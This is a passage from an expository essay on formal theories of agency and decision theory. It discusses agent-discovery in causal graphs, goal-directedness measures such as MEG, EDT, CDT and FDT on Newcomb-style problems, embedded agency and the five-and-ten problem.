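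In another example, a human can override a machine's choices. The machine's choice and the action finally taken are separate variables, and the algorithms mark the choice as the decision. The machine's decision rule responds to how the human overrides its choices, because ignoring this would usually make them worse.

### Several machines and a hot processor

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss an agent that runs on several machines, but their Agency Identification algorithm assigns all the machines' outputs to one agent if those outputs serve the same utility node.

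Unfortunately, the algorithm also merges separate agents that have a common goal. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it has to infer from what the human does. The human and robot share a utility node, so the algorithm treats them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong and hope to fix it by considering what each agent remembers.

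The overheating robot is harder to represent in a mechanised graph, where each ordinary variable can have only one mechanism as a parent. If the robot's heat depended directly on its decision rule, because some rules require more computation than others, the heat would have two mechanism parents, its own mechanism and the decision rule. The discovery algorithm would then return an error.

A modeller could instead draw an arrow from the decision rule to the heat's mechanism, as in the mechanised graph for Newcomb's problem. But the proofs assume that an agent picks its best rule with all other mechanisms held fixed, so the robot would ignore its rule's effect on the heat.

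It seems better to add the amount of computing as an ordinary variable, with arrows to the action and the heat. If the robot does less computing when the experimenter increases the penalty for overheating, and stops making this adjustment when computing no longer has any effect, the algorithm marks the amount of computing as a decision.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat that turns on a heater in a cold room isn't an agent by itself under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though it seems to have a goal. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

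They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze the policy after training. If its actions then start to have different effects, the frozen policy doesn't adapt, though retraining in the new environment would produce a different one. The agent is therefore the training process and the policy together.

This may seem odd to someone worried about what a trained system will do, since the frozen policy is the part that acts. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Their verdict also leads to the right prediction. If the developers move a frozen policy to a warehouse where its controls work in reverse, it will act as it did before, no matter how purposeful it looked in the old warehouse.

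However, if we include the creation process, surprising things can count as agents. Moths on dark trees may evolve dark wings because birds eat the moths that stand out. If the trees became pale, later generations would become pale too, but only if wing colour still affected survival. Wing colour therefore passes the tests for a decision node with survival as its utility, although no moth chooses its colour.

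### Verdicts that depend on the chosen variables

The algorithms start with a list of variables that someone has chosen, and a different list can produce a different decision node. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer's blueprint, which affects the finished thermometer and therefore whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
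| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the temperature scale changed, the designer would draw a different blueprint. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint sees only that the thermometer would have been different, and so treats the thermometer as the decision. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable.

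The number of agents can also change with the choice of variables. In a model of actor-critic training that includes all the variables, the algorithms find two agents. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic, they find one agent trying to get rewards.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, because every measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They take properties that philosophers regard as essential to agency and argue that each depends on the frame.

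This is harmless when we can translate between descriptions, as with the thermometer. It causes more trouble when the modeller doesn't know which variables matter. If the mouse is seeking warmth, and the warm spot is always next to the cheese, a model without a variable for warmth will make cheese look like the goal. The modeller could discover the mistake by moving the cheese and the warm spot separately, but would have to think of warmth first.

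Kenton and colleagues also advise choosing variables so that the values of each one cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. For a decision node, this means the action set has to be complete before the experiments begin. The experiments can show which of the listed actions the mouse takes when the cheese moves, but not that the modeller forgot to list "stay put".

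### Systems that adapt while they run

Frozen systems can still adapt. Suppose a thermostat tests its heater each morning by sending the "on" command for five minutes. If the room gets colder, the thermostat swaps its "on" and "off" commands for the rest of the day. Its program never changes, but the thermostat still works if someone reverses the heater overnight.

Whether this thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as its decision rule. It is an agent if the rule is the commands it follows after the test, because those change with the heater. But the whole program, including the test, stays the same, so if we count that as the rule, the thermostat is no more an agent than an ordinary one.

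A language model with fixed weights raises the same difficulty. If its prompt warns that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, the model may well stop using that command. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell humans about such changes. We can tell the model in the same way, even though its weights are fixed, like those of the policies they exclude.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of bandit algorithms supports counting such adaptation. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines, and learns from the payouts. They draw two rounds, with an arrow from the first payout to the decision rule for the second round. They then drop the first round's choice and payout and merge the two copies of each mechanism. The merged diagram has an arrow from the payout's mechanism to the decision rule, and this arrow identifies the algorithm as an agent.

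MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their version of the example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it. The algorithm finds an agent if the modeller calls the cheese's position a mechanism, but not if the modeller calls it an ordinary variable, even though the causal structure is essentially the same. Kenton and colleagues do suggest that mechanism interventions last across episodes while object-level interventions affect only one, but the modeller still has to decide what counts as an episode.

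### The cost of the experiments

MacDermott and colleagues also say that the method is theoretical, not something people can apply in practice. Ruling out an arrow into the mouse's decision rule requires letting the mouse settle into a new rule under each of 16 combinations. Its position can depend deterministically on its choice in four ways, by matching the choice, reversing it, always being left, or always being right, and getting the cheese can likewise depend on position in four ways. With a chain of nine two-valued variables after the decision, there would be 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations.

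Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods exist, and they expect experiments in software simulations to take few resources. That is probably true for a bandit algorithm. But if the agent is a training process and a frozen policy together, each combination requires training another policy, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

### Drawing the boundary by stipulation

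A designer can avoid this search by stipulating where the agent ends. A Cartesian world model does so with four sets: environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. Three functions describe how they interact:

- *execute* takes an environmental state and an action and returns the next environmental state, possibly at random;
- *observe* takes the new environmental state and the action and returns an observation;
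- *orient* takes the observation and the agent's old internal state and returns its new one.

The agent supplies a fourth function, *decide*, which maps internal states to actions. Without this function, the description is complete except for how the agent chooses, as in a structural causal influence model.

Stipulating the boundary determines what the actions are, but not whether the agent chooses an action or a whole *decide* function. With three internal states and two actions, the agent has two options if it chooses an action and 2³ = 8 if it chooses a function. Functional decision theory is similar in that it treats the output of a function, instead of an action, as the decision.

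The overheating robot doesn't fit easily into a Cartesian world model either. Its computing is internal, and in such a model nothing internal can affect the environment except through an action. If the designer counts the processor's temperature as an internal state, a hot day can affect it only through an observation. An agent that learns it is made of the same material as its surroundings might also redraw the boundary between itself and the environment in its own world model, and add "become a different sort of agent" to its list of actions.

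For many artificial systems, though, the stipulation matches their design. A chess program, for example, receives a position and returns a legal move. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence partly as the ability to expand or reorganise one's own sets of states, actions and outcomes, and argues that current AI lacks this ability because designers fix those sets.

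A language model's action set depends on the level of description. The set of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can output is fixed. But if another program runs that text as commands, the model can write and run new software, so nobody can list in advance everything it could do.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test for agency with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility than by assuming it chooses at random.

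Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To calculate its score, we consider hypothetical mice that pursue cheese with varying competence but are otherwise as random as possible. The one that best predicts the real mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

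Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, MEG can score a frozen policy as goal-directed, but it can also score the rock in the pipe that way. If we treat the rock's size as a decision with three options (too small, just right and too big), the best option has probability 1 and the rock scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10, more than the perfect mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence there is that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random. That makes the result less absurd, since a rock of exactly the right size is some evidence that somebody put it there on purpose. But one would need an experiment, such as widening the pipe, to tell purpose from luck. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to interventions in future work.

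The score also depends on which variables define the goal. Any deterministic policy scores the maximum for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. In a small grid world with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for its true reward when there was one goal square and 18.9 when there were four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm instead searched for the utility that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed near 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares.

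Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective, because it measures only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and whichever way the mouse goes, it falls in. A mouse trying to reach the black hole looks the same as one wandering at random. This is a weak objection to MEG. MEG is zero whenever all policies are equally good, and zero is the right score here because the mouse's behaviour is no evidence of whether it is trying to reach the black hole.

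Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger objection about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply food. Swapping the cheese for bread would rule out some of these goals, but there are always finer distinctions to test. They infer that goal-directedness isn't objective. A more modest conclusion is that an experiment can compare only the goals its variables can distinguish.

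A method by Everitt and others separates unwillingness from inability. The researchers first measure what a system can do in controlled tasks, then calculate the best it could achieve with those abilities and compare this with what it does. With this method, a mouse too weak to reach the cheese would no longer be mistaken for one that is indifferent to it.

### Measuring influence instead of goals

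Some work from 2026 measures how much a system's actions affect the world or its own observations, without considering what the system wants. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about the observations it expects to follow. They simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze, vary the structure of its world model, and use empowerment to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency.

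We can calculate a similar quantity for the mouse on the ice, if it observes where it ends up. If the mouse never slipped, its choice would determine its position, and its empowerment would be one bit. With a 25% chance of slipping, its empowerment is about a fifth of a bit. Moving the cheese reverses the mouse's best choice but doesn't change its empowerment, so a system can have high empowerment without having a goal.

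*From Prediction to Self* (2026) tests for influence with small neural systems that predict their own observations. In one group, a system's internal state determines its actions. In a control group, noise with the same average, variance and correlation over time replaces the actions. The experiment also hides the actions from the predictor while still letting them affect the observations. If the prediction errors then rise, the predictor was relying on the effects of the system's actions. A system can pass this test even if its policy wouldn't change when those effects change, so passing doesn't show that the system is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

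*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the agent and its environment as two interacting parts of one system, and the observer decides where to divide them. The experimenter disturbs one part at random and measures how the other responds. The boundary, the scale of observation and the length of the trial are part of the experimental setup. Someone studying the overheating robot would therefore have to decide, before taking any measurements, whether its cooling fan is part of the agent.

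## Where the decision procedure ends and the rest of the system begins

Once we have settled what belongs to an agent, we can divide it into parts. Decision theorists usually separate its world model from its decision procedure, which helps them work out what went wrong when the agent does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this division when they say that an agent's loss at chess reveals little about its decision-making if its world model describes checkers.

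### The case for the separation

The argument behind that remark has two premises and a conclusion:

- A decision theory is a function, so what it returns for each set of inputs is all there is to it.
- We can judge whether the inputs are accurate without looking at what the agent then chooses.
- We can therefore trace a bad result to a bad model or to a bad choice.

In the post-choosing example, political posts actually get 0.74 clicks per user and apolitical ones 0.68, but a system that underestimates polarisation expects only 0.62 from political posts. Suppose some copies of this system also have a sign error that makes them pick the post with the lowest expected clicks.

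| | Accurate model | Model that underestimates polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest | Political, 0.74 | Apolitical, 0.68 |
| Picks the lowest | Apolitical, 0.68 | Political, 0.74 |

An engineer can't tell from the number of clicks which part is faulty, and the system with both faults does as well as the one with neither. But if she can look inside the system, she can compare its estimates with real click rates. She can also give the choosing routine some made-up numbers and check whether it picks the largest. Neither test depends on the other, and in a lot of ordinary software the estimates can be separated from the choosing routine this simply.

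### Where the inputs start

The dispute over the hospital records was partly about whether a decision theory starts from a problem description or from a finished model. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and one of the agents in it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. The equations in *Functional Decision Theory* start from a finished model.

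The decision theory also affects what the model must contain. A probability distribution without a causal graph can be useless to a CDT agent, even if it is perfectly accurate.

An EDT agent updates its model on what it sees and an FDT agent doesn't, so the theories put learning from observation in different places. Suppose a designer attaches an FDT routine to a learning program that updates on everything. When the program observes a full transparent box, it gives the routine probabilities under which box B is full whatever the agent does. The routine then takes both boxes, like the updateful version of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe. An engineer who tested the two parts separately might miss the problem.

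Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* draws the line elsewhere, treating the construction of hypotheticals as separate from choosing. Many philosophers have thought that CDT faces a new kind of problem when an agent has foreknowledge of the consequences of her choice. Gallow argues that some of these are instead problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which concern how to reason about what would happen if something were so. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, treat the way an agent constructs hypotheticals as the main thing that distinguishes one decision theory from another.

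A decision theory can still be a function under any of these accounts. But people who agree about everything an agent did could disagree about whether its decision theory was at fault, because they have different functions in mind.

### Beliefs about one's own choice

The model can include the agent's beliefs about what she will choose, so it is harder to argue that we can judge the inputs before looking at the choice.

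EDT ignores any action that the agent is certain she won't take. An EDT agent who is certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem therefore takes one, and the same holds for taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn (1977) with the general point that an EDT agent with extreme enough beliefs about her own actions might do anything, regardless of what else she knows.

Both beliefs are accurate. The confident one-boxer and the confident two-boxer use the same equation in the same situation, yet with a 99% predictor they average $990,000 and $11,000 respectively. Neither an inaccurate model nor a difference in procedure can explain this gap. Yudkowsky and Soares blame EDT, since a CDT or FDT agent's answer to this problem doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to give it.

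CDT has a similar weakness in other problems, though. When Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, a CDT agent needs a probability r that she will stay, because this is also the probability that Death is in Damascus:

EU(stay) = (1 − r) × $1,000,000

EU(flee) = r × $1,000,000 − $1,000

She flees if r is above 0.5005 and stays if it is below. The EDT agent's confident beliefs about her choice always come true, while the CDT agent's never do. In both cases, we can't check whether the belief is accurate before looking at the choice.

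Two well-known fixes for EDT change the input without changing the equation. One is ratification, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. The agent asks whether each option would still look best once she had decided on it.

| She has settled on | Chance box B is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

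Only two-boxing passes the ratification test in Newcomb's problem. The other repair is Eells's tickle defence, under which an agent who has noticed her own leanings also takes both boxes. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ratification and a version of Eells's defence as methods for constructing P that push the probability of one-boxing to zero, so that the ordinary EDT equation returns two-boxing. With either repair, an EDT agent can also smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

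So whether EDT recommends one box or two depends on how the agent builds P. The equation is the same throughout, which could support separating the decision procedure from the world model, but ratification uses the decision procedure to build P, its own input. To find a consistent P, the agent has to consider what she would choose, which itself depends on P.

Soares and Fallenstein judge ratification and similar repairs to EDT largely unsuccessful so far, and they use a version of the termite letter to show where Eells's defence fails. In their example, an AI system that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can perfectly predict the system demands $100 million on the same terms as the letter. EDT systems pay and lose an average of $100.2 million, while systems that refuse lose an average of $0.6 million.

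Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defence doesn't apply to this case. The reason is probably that the predictor is perfect. If an agent notices which way it is leaning, that can make its choice uninformative about the prediction only if the choice and the prediction sometimes differ.

Some philosophers think that deliberation limits what an agent can believe about her choice. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* discusses attempts to use our ordinary beliefs to explain why we seem free, and notes that some of these accounts restrict which options are available to a deliberating agent. If these accounts are right, the action set depends on the world model, as it already does in EDT.

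### Different parts, same behaviour

An engineer who can't inspect a system's internals has only its behaviour as evidence, and several combinations of decision theory and world model can produce the same behaviour.

EDT, CDT and FDT often return the same action, even when the agents using them have the same accurate model. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this happens if the action causes every correlation between itself and other events. That is true of the palm-surgery problem and often of everyday decisions, so someone could watch an agent make thousands of everyday decisions without learning which theory it uses.

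Newcomb's problem distinguishes EDT from CDT only if we already know something about the agent's model. Yudkowsky and Soares represent the EDT agent's beliefs as a network with arrows from her action to her predisposition, and from there to the prediction and the contents of box B. They warn that the arrow from the action represents a correlation, not a cause. If a CDT agent mistakes this network for a causal graph, intervening on her action also changes the contents of box B in her model. She calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box, as an EDT agent would.

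We can use the same trick in any problem where the agent's P gives every action some probability after every observation. List the variables with the observations first, the action next and everything else afterwards, and draw an arrow from each variable to all the later ones. Every probability distribution factorises over a graph like this. Intervening on the action cuts only the arrows from the observations, and CDT conditions on the observations anyway. So for this graph

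E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x) = E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

and CDT makes the same choices as EDT.

EDT can imitate CDT as well. We replace the agent's P with a distribution in which she picks her action by tossing a coin and everything else responds as it would to an intervention. Conditioning on an action in the new distribution gives the same result as intervening on it in the old one. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent would then believe her choice is independent of the prediction and take both boxes.

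Agents with different decision theories can also act the same way if they draw the boundaries around themselves differently. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their environment, describes two robots with the same source code and the same experiences. Depending on where a robot draws the boundary around itself, it might think it controls both robots' actions or only its own. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a CDT robot that believes its choice moves both bodies will cooperate, and so will an FDT robot that believes it has only one body.

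An obvious objection is that some of these models are false. The CDT agent who takes one box believes that the contents of box B would change if someone else moved her hand after the predictor had left. We could test this belief by tossing a coin to decide which boxes she gets, then asking her to bet on whether box B is full. She would bet that it is full if the coin gives her only box B and empty if it gives her both, while an EDT agent who understood the situation would not bet this way.

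This is a good test, but someone determined to describe her as an EDT agent could give her a P in which the coin and the prediction are correlated. That would be a strange belief, and we would be right to prefer the simpler description. But her behaviour fits both descriptions, so we would be relying on a view about which models are plausible. A program that stores P and G in one file and the choosing routine in another doesn't raise this problem, because anyone can read the files. With a trained neural network, we may have to assume something about its model to identify its decision theory, or the other way round.

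### Thinking and looking as choices

An agent with limited time has to choose what to think about, so it makes some choices before it finishes its model, not only afterwards as the separation suggests. Thinking can also have effects of its own, as it does for the robot that overheats.

*Knowledge is Freedom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of such an agent. The environment contains a number from 1 to 4. Before acting, the agent has time to work out whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both.

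Suppose we pay this agent $10 if it correctly reports whether the number is odd and $6 if it correctly reports whether the number is greater than 2. It can work out only one answer and has to guess the other. Working out whether the number is odd earns $10 + $3 = $13 on average, and working out whether it is greater than 2 earns $5 + $6 = $11. If we swapped the payments, the agent should work out whether the number is greater than 2 instead, and would end up with a different model of the same number. A learning program without information about the payments couldn't determine which of these models to build.

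The post also defines knowledge in terms of choice. An agent has a set of policies she could carry out. She knows a fact if the set also contains every conditional policy that assigns one of these policies to each way the fact might turn out. For example, if she could press a red button or a green one, and she knows whether the sky is blue, then she could also press red if it is blue and green if it isn't.

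So an agent with a real choice can't know what she will do. Suppose she could always press red and could always press green. If she knew her own action, she could also follow the policy "press green wherever I press red, and press red wherever I don't". Nobody can follow that policy, so she doesn't know her own action.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on an unusual definition under which an agent with only one possible action counts as knowing everything. The post admits this is weird, and one commenter suggests requiring that the agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge by acting differently in different cases. The post also doesn't explain what it means that an agent "could" carry out a policy, and its author admits being confused about this. Another commenter suggests that "could" refers to a kind of subjective possibility, covering whatever the agent's own reasoning can't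 rule out.

In the discussion under the post, the author uses the phrase "epistemics first, decision second" for a view they want to abandon, in which a self-contained system forms beliefs and a decision system then acts on them. The author thinks the decision system should be inside the belief-forming system, or at least interact with it. Their example is a world where you can do magic if and only if you believe you can. You should believe you can, the author argues, but you can reach that belief only if you choose your beliefs partly for their results.

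A commenter objected that decision theory is for situations where the world judges you by your decisions. If the world can also judge your internal state, no decision theory can be optimal, because the world could simply punish you for using it. This is similar to the argument about whether Newcomb's predictor is fair, and it seems to be an adequate reply to the magic example. The commenter then asked for other arguments, and the author gave four:

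- An agent can go wrong by proving what it will do before it has decided what to do.
- The justification for forming beliefs in a particular way should come from decision theory. The author's example is complete class theorems, which show, roughly, that any decision rule that isn't needlessly bad behaves as if it maximised expected utility for some set of probabilities.
- In the Sleeping Beauty problem, we should stop asking what the agent believes and ask which gambles she should take.
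- At some point an agent has to think about what to think about, and its decision system has to influence this.

The commenter thought the points about premature proofs and choosing what to think about were strong, but said the other two just sounded like updateless decision theory.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She buys two tickets after tails and only one after heads, so she breaks even at a price of about 67 cents. If only one purchase counts, she breaks even at 50 cents. Her best choice is clear in both cases, whichever probability is right.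 This suggests that we can sometimes choose well without first agreeing on what to believe, but not that the choice should determine the belief.

The need to choose what to think about is a better objection to the usual order, but it doesn't get rid of the separation, because an agent can treat "work out whether the number is odd" as one more action. It can use a rough model to decide what to think about, think about it, and then use the improved model to decide what to do. Another commenter worried that this leads to endless recursion, since deciding what to think about also takes thought. A designer can stop the recursion with a fixed rule, such as a one-second limit on planning what to think about. The model and the procedure are then distinct at each step, even though each keeps changing the other's inputs.

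Observing can be a choice too, and agents with different decision theories can value the same observation differently. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. She averages about $11,000 if she can see, but $990,000 if the predictor knows that she will be blindfolded, because that puts her back in the original problem. The blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her, although it makes her model less informative. An FDT agent would have no use for it. We therefore sometimes need to know which decision theory an agent uses to tell whether a more informative model would help it.

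### An agent inside its own model

*Embedded Agency* uses two characters to illustrate the difference between two kinds of agent. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only with a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself.

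AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. It assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

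Emmy is part of the world she acts in. Her brain is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. This rules out the usual form of Bayesian reasoning, which normally starts with many complete hypotheses and eliminates those that don't fit the evidence. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, so she may change or damage the parts she thinks with. The action she will take is also a fact about her environment.

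This last difference matters most for separating the decision procedure from the world model. We can give Alexei's decision procedure a complete model of the game and ask it for the best button to press. But a complete model of Emmy's world would include the output of her decision procedure, so it would already contain the answer the procedure is supposed to find.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* shows what can go wrong in a trivial-sounding problem where an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

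The agent and its universe are both programs, and each can refer to the other's source code. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the universe pays out whichever it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs about what would happen if it took each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that no proof favoring the $5 could exist.

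We can call this sentence S: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
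5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent knows its own source code, so it can prove this conditional too.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□S → S) → □S.
7. So S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

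The agent's reasoning is valid, and everything it has proved is true. It never takes the $10, so it never finds out what would have happened if it had. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and notes that the agent can't correct the error by learning or thinking more.

The outcome depends partly on how we set up the agent. As it stands, only a proof in favour of the $5 overrides the default. We could instead have the agent look for any proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. In the simple universe, it would quickly prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it would take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If we replaced the universe with an equivalent program whose behaviour was harder to work out, the proof of the correct payoffs would get longer and the spurious one might come first.

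According to *Embedded Agency*, the uncertainty a real agent would have about its situation or its own hardware often doesn't prevent this mistake. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the mistake within that 95%. If the agent's only doubt about itself is that its hardware might fail, it will reason that it would take the $10 only after a failure, as in the cosmic ray problem.

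Agents that aren't logic-based also have to avoid confusing two sorts of "if". Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learned that she had picked the $1, we might guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked the $1 instead of the $100 in the situation as it actually was, she would just have been poorer.

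The five-and-ten problem doesn't refute the separation. The agent's model is accurate, so by the usual test the fault must be in its procedure, specifically in how it considers taking the $10. It treats "what would happen if I did" as a logical "if … then". A CDT agent whose causal diagram has an arrow from its action to the payout would intervene on the action, calculate a payout of $5 for one choice and $10 for the other, and take the $10.

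The example casts doubt on the idea that a better model can only help an agent that chooses well. This agent fails because it knows so much about itself. *Knowledge is Freedom* warns about this problem in agents that prove what they will do before they decide.

### Ideal agents and real ones

Defenders of the separation can reply that it applies to ideal agents, and that there are good reasons to study those first. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody could run the ideal procedure they are looking for, but they want it because it would show that we fully understand what a good decision is. They argue that someone who can't define the best decision in theory probably isn't ready to design a program that looks for it in practice.

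Giving the agent unlimited time answers the objection about choosing what to think about, because it can then work out both whether the number is odd and how large it is. But idealisation doesn't remove the agent's beliefs about its own choice, and in the five-and-ten problem it leads to a worse choice. An agent that stops looking for proofs early takes the $10 by default, and only one that searches for long enough convinces itself to take the $5.

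That also complicates the argument that limited agents will share the strengths and weaknesses of ideal ones. The argument seems right for a doctor using EDT, who would misread the hospital records the same way whether she was quick or slow at arithmetic. It is less convincing when a failure appears only after a lot of reasoning.

A more direct reply is that an agent can model itself without knowing what it will do, or at least without using that knowledge when it compares its options. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent who is almost certain that she will take one box, and is therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. Despite this confidence, she still takes only one box, because when she evaluates taking both, she changes the output variable and lets the prediction change with it. In that hypothetical, box B is probably empty.

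The FDT agent's hypothetical is logically impossible, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians routinely work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that the agent may need only a small part of this ability. She has to know how a predictor's guess would differ if her output differed, but not what would follow from every false statement in mathematics.

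If this works, neither self-reference nor confidence about her own choice prevents us from separating her model from her procedure. But she avoids spurious reasoning only because her graph specifies what depends on her output, and the FDT equation takes that graph as given. The CDT agent who correctly takes the $10 also relies on a graph that someone else drew.

An agent without such a graph could try each action occasionally and see what happens, which *Embedded Agency* calls epsilon-exploration. Suppose an agent that believes the $10 bill is worthless plays the game 1,000 times and takes that bill at random in 1% of rounds. It will take the bill about ten times and get $10 each time. For this to work, the agent has to play many similar games and sometimes take actions that its current model rates as worse, so its decision procedure can't pick the action with the highest expected payout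 in every round.

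## How the inputs are learned, and what happens when they are wrong

An agent that occasionally takes actions it rates as worse, as in epsilon-exploration, collects evidence for its world model. EDT, CDT and FDT use different probabilities, so they need different evidence.

### What evidence each theory needs

MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can learn EDT's inputs by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they observe, choose and receive. To learn CDT's inputs, we need the randomised trial they describe, in which the predictor can't foresee which agent gets which action.

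Suppose 1,000 people face Newcomb's problem. If no one interferes with their choices, 600 would take one box and 400 would take both, and the predictor correctly predicts 99% of the choices in each group.

| Source of the data | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| A coin assigns the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee it | $598,000 | $599,000 |
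| A coin assigns the boxes, and the predictor foresees it 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the second row, the predictor has filled box B for 594 of the one-boxers and 4 of the two-boxers. The coin then decides what these people take, regardless of what they would have chosen, so taking both boxes adds exactly $1,000. In the third row, the trial gives the same figures as observation, and a CDT agent who relied on it would take one box.

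It is hard to decide which agents are similar enough to learn from by watching. In the HAART dispute, the doctors in the records had seen how sick their patients were and the current doctor hadn't, so their results were a poor guide to what hers would be.

Applying FDT requires knowing what would happen if the agent's decision function had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows how to learn this from observation and experiment, even in principle, and that doing so would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

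Suppose we watch 1,000 pairs of identical programs play the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and each pair always makes matching choices. We would expect this if each program's choice logically determines its twin's, but also if the shared source code is an ordinary common cause. To distinguish these by experiment, we would have to make the same function return a different output, and editing the code doesn't do that. If we edit one copy, the programs are no longer twins, and if we edit both, we learn about a different function.

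Watching the twins reveals a correlation, which is all EDT needs. Observation is also enough for updateless EDT, though the data must include each agent's decision rule. The rule is easier to get for software, where we can read the code, than for people, whose rules we have to infer from what they do.

### What an agent learns from its own actions

An agent may have no one else to watch, in which case it has to learn from its own choices. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, treat each of these choices as an intervention. Their agent knows which variables affect which, but not the probabilities. In each round it does the following:

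1. It treats its current estimates as if they were true.
2. It chooses the action with the highest probability of causing the outcome it wants.
3. It observes the result and updates its estimates.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a doctor looking for the best treatment for a patient. Over 200 rounds it earned about as much reward as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and over 100 rounds slightly more. It also learned the probabilities in a causal model, which could help explain its choices. But they tested only one small scenario and have no proof that the method converges on the best action. They leave for future work the case where the agent doesn't know the causal graph.

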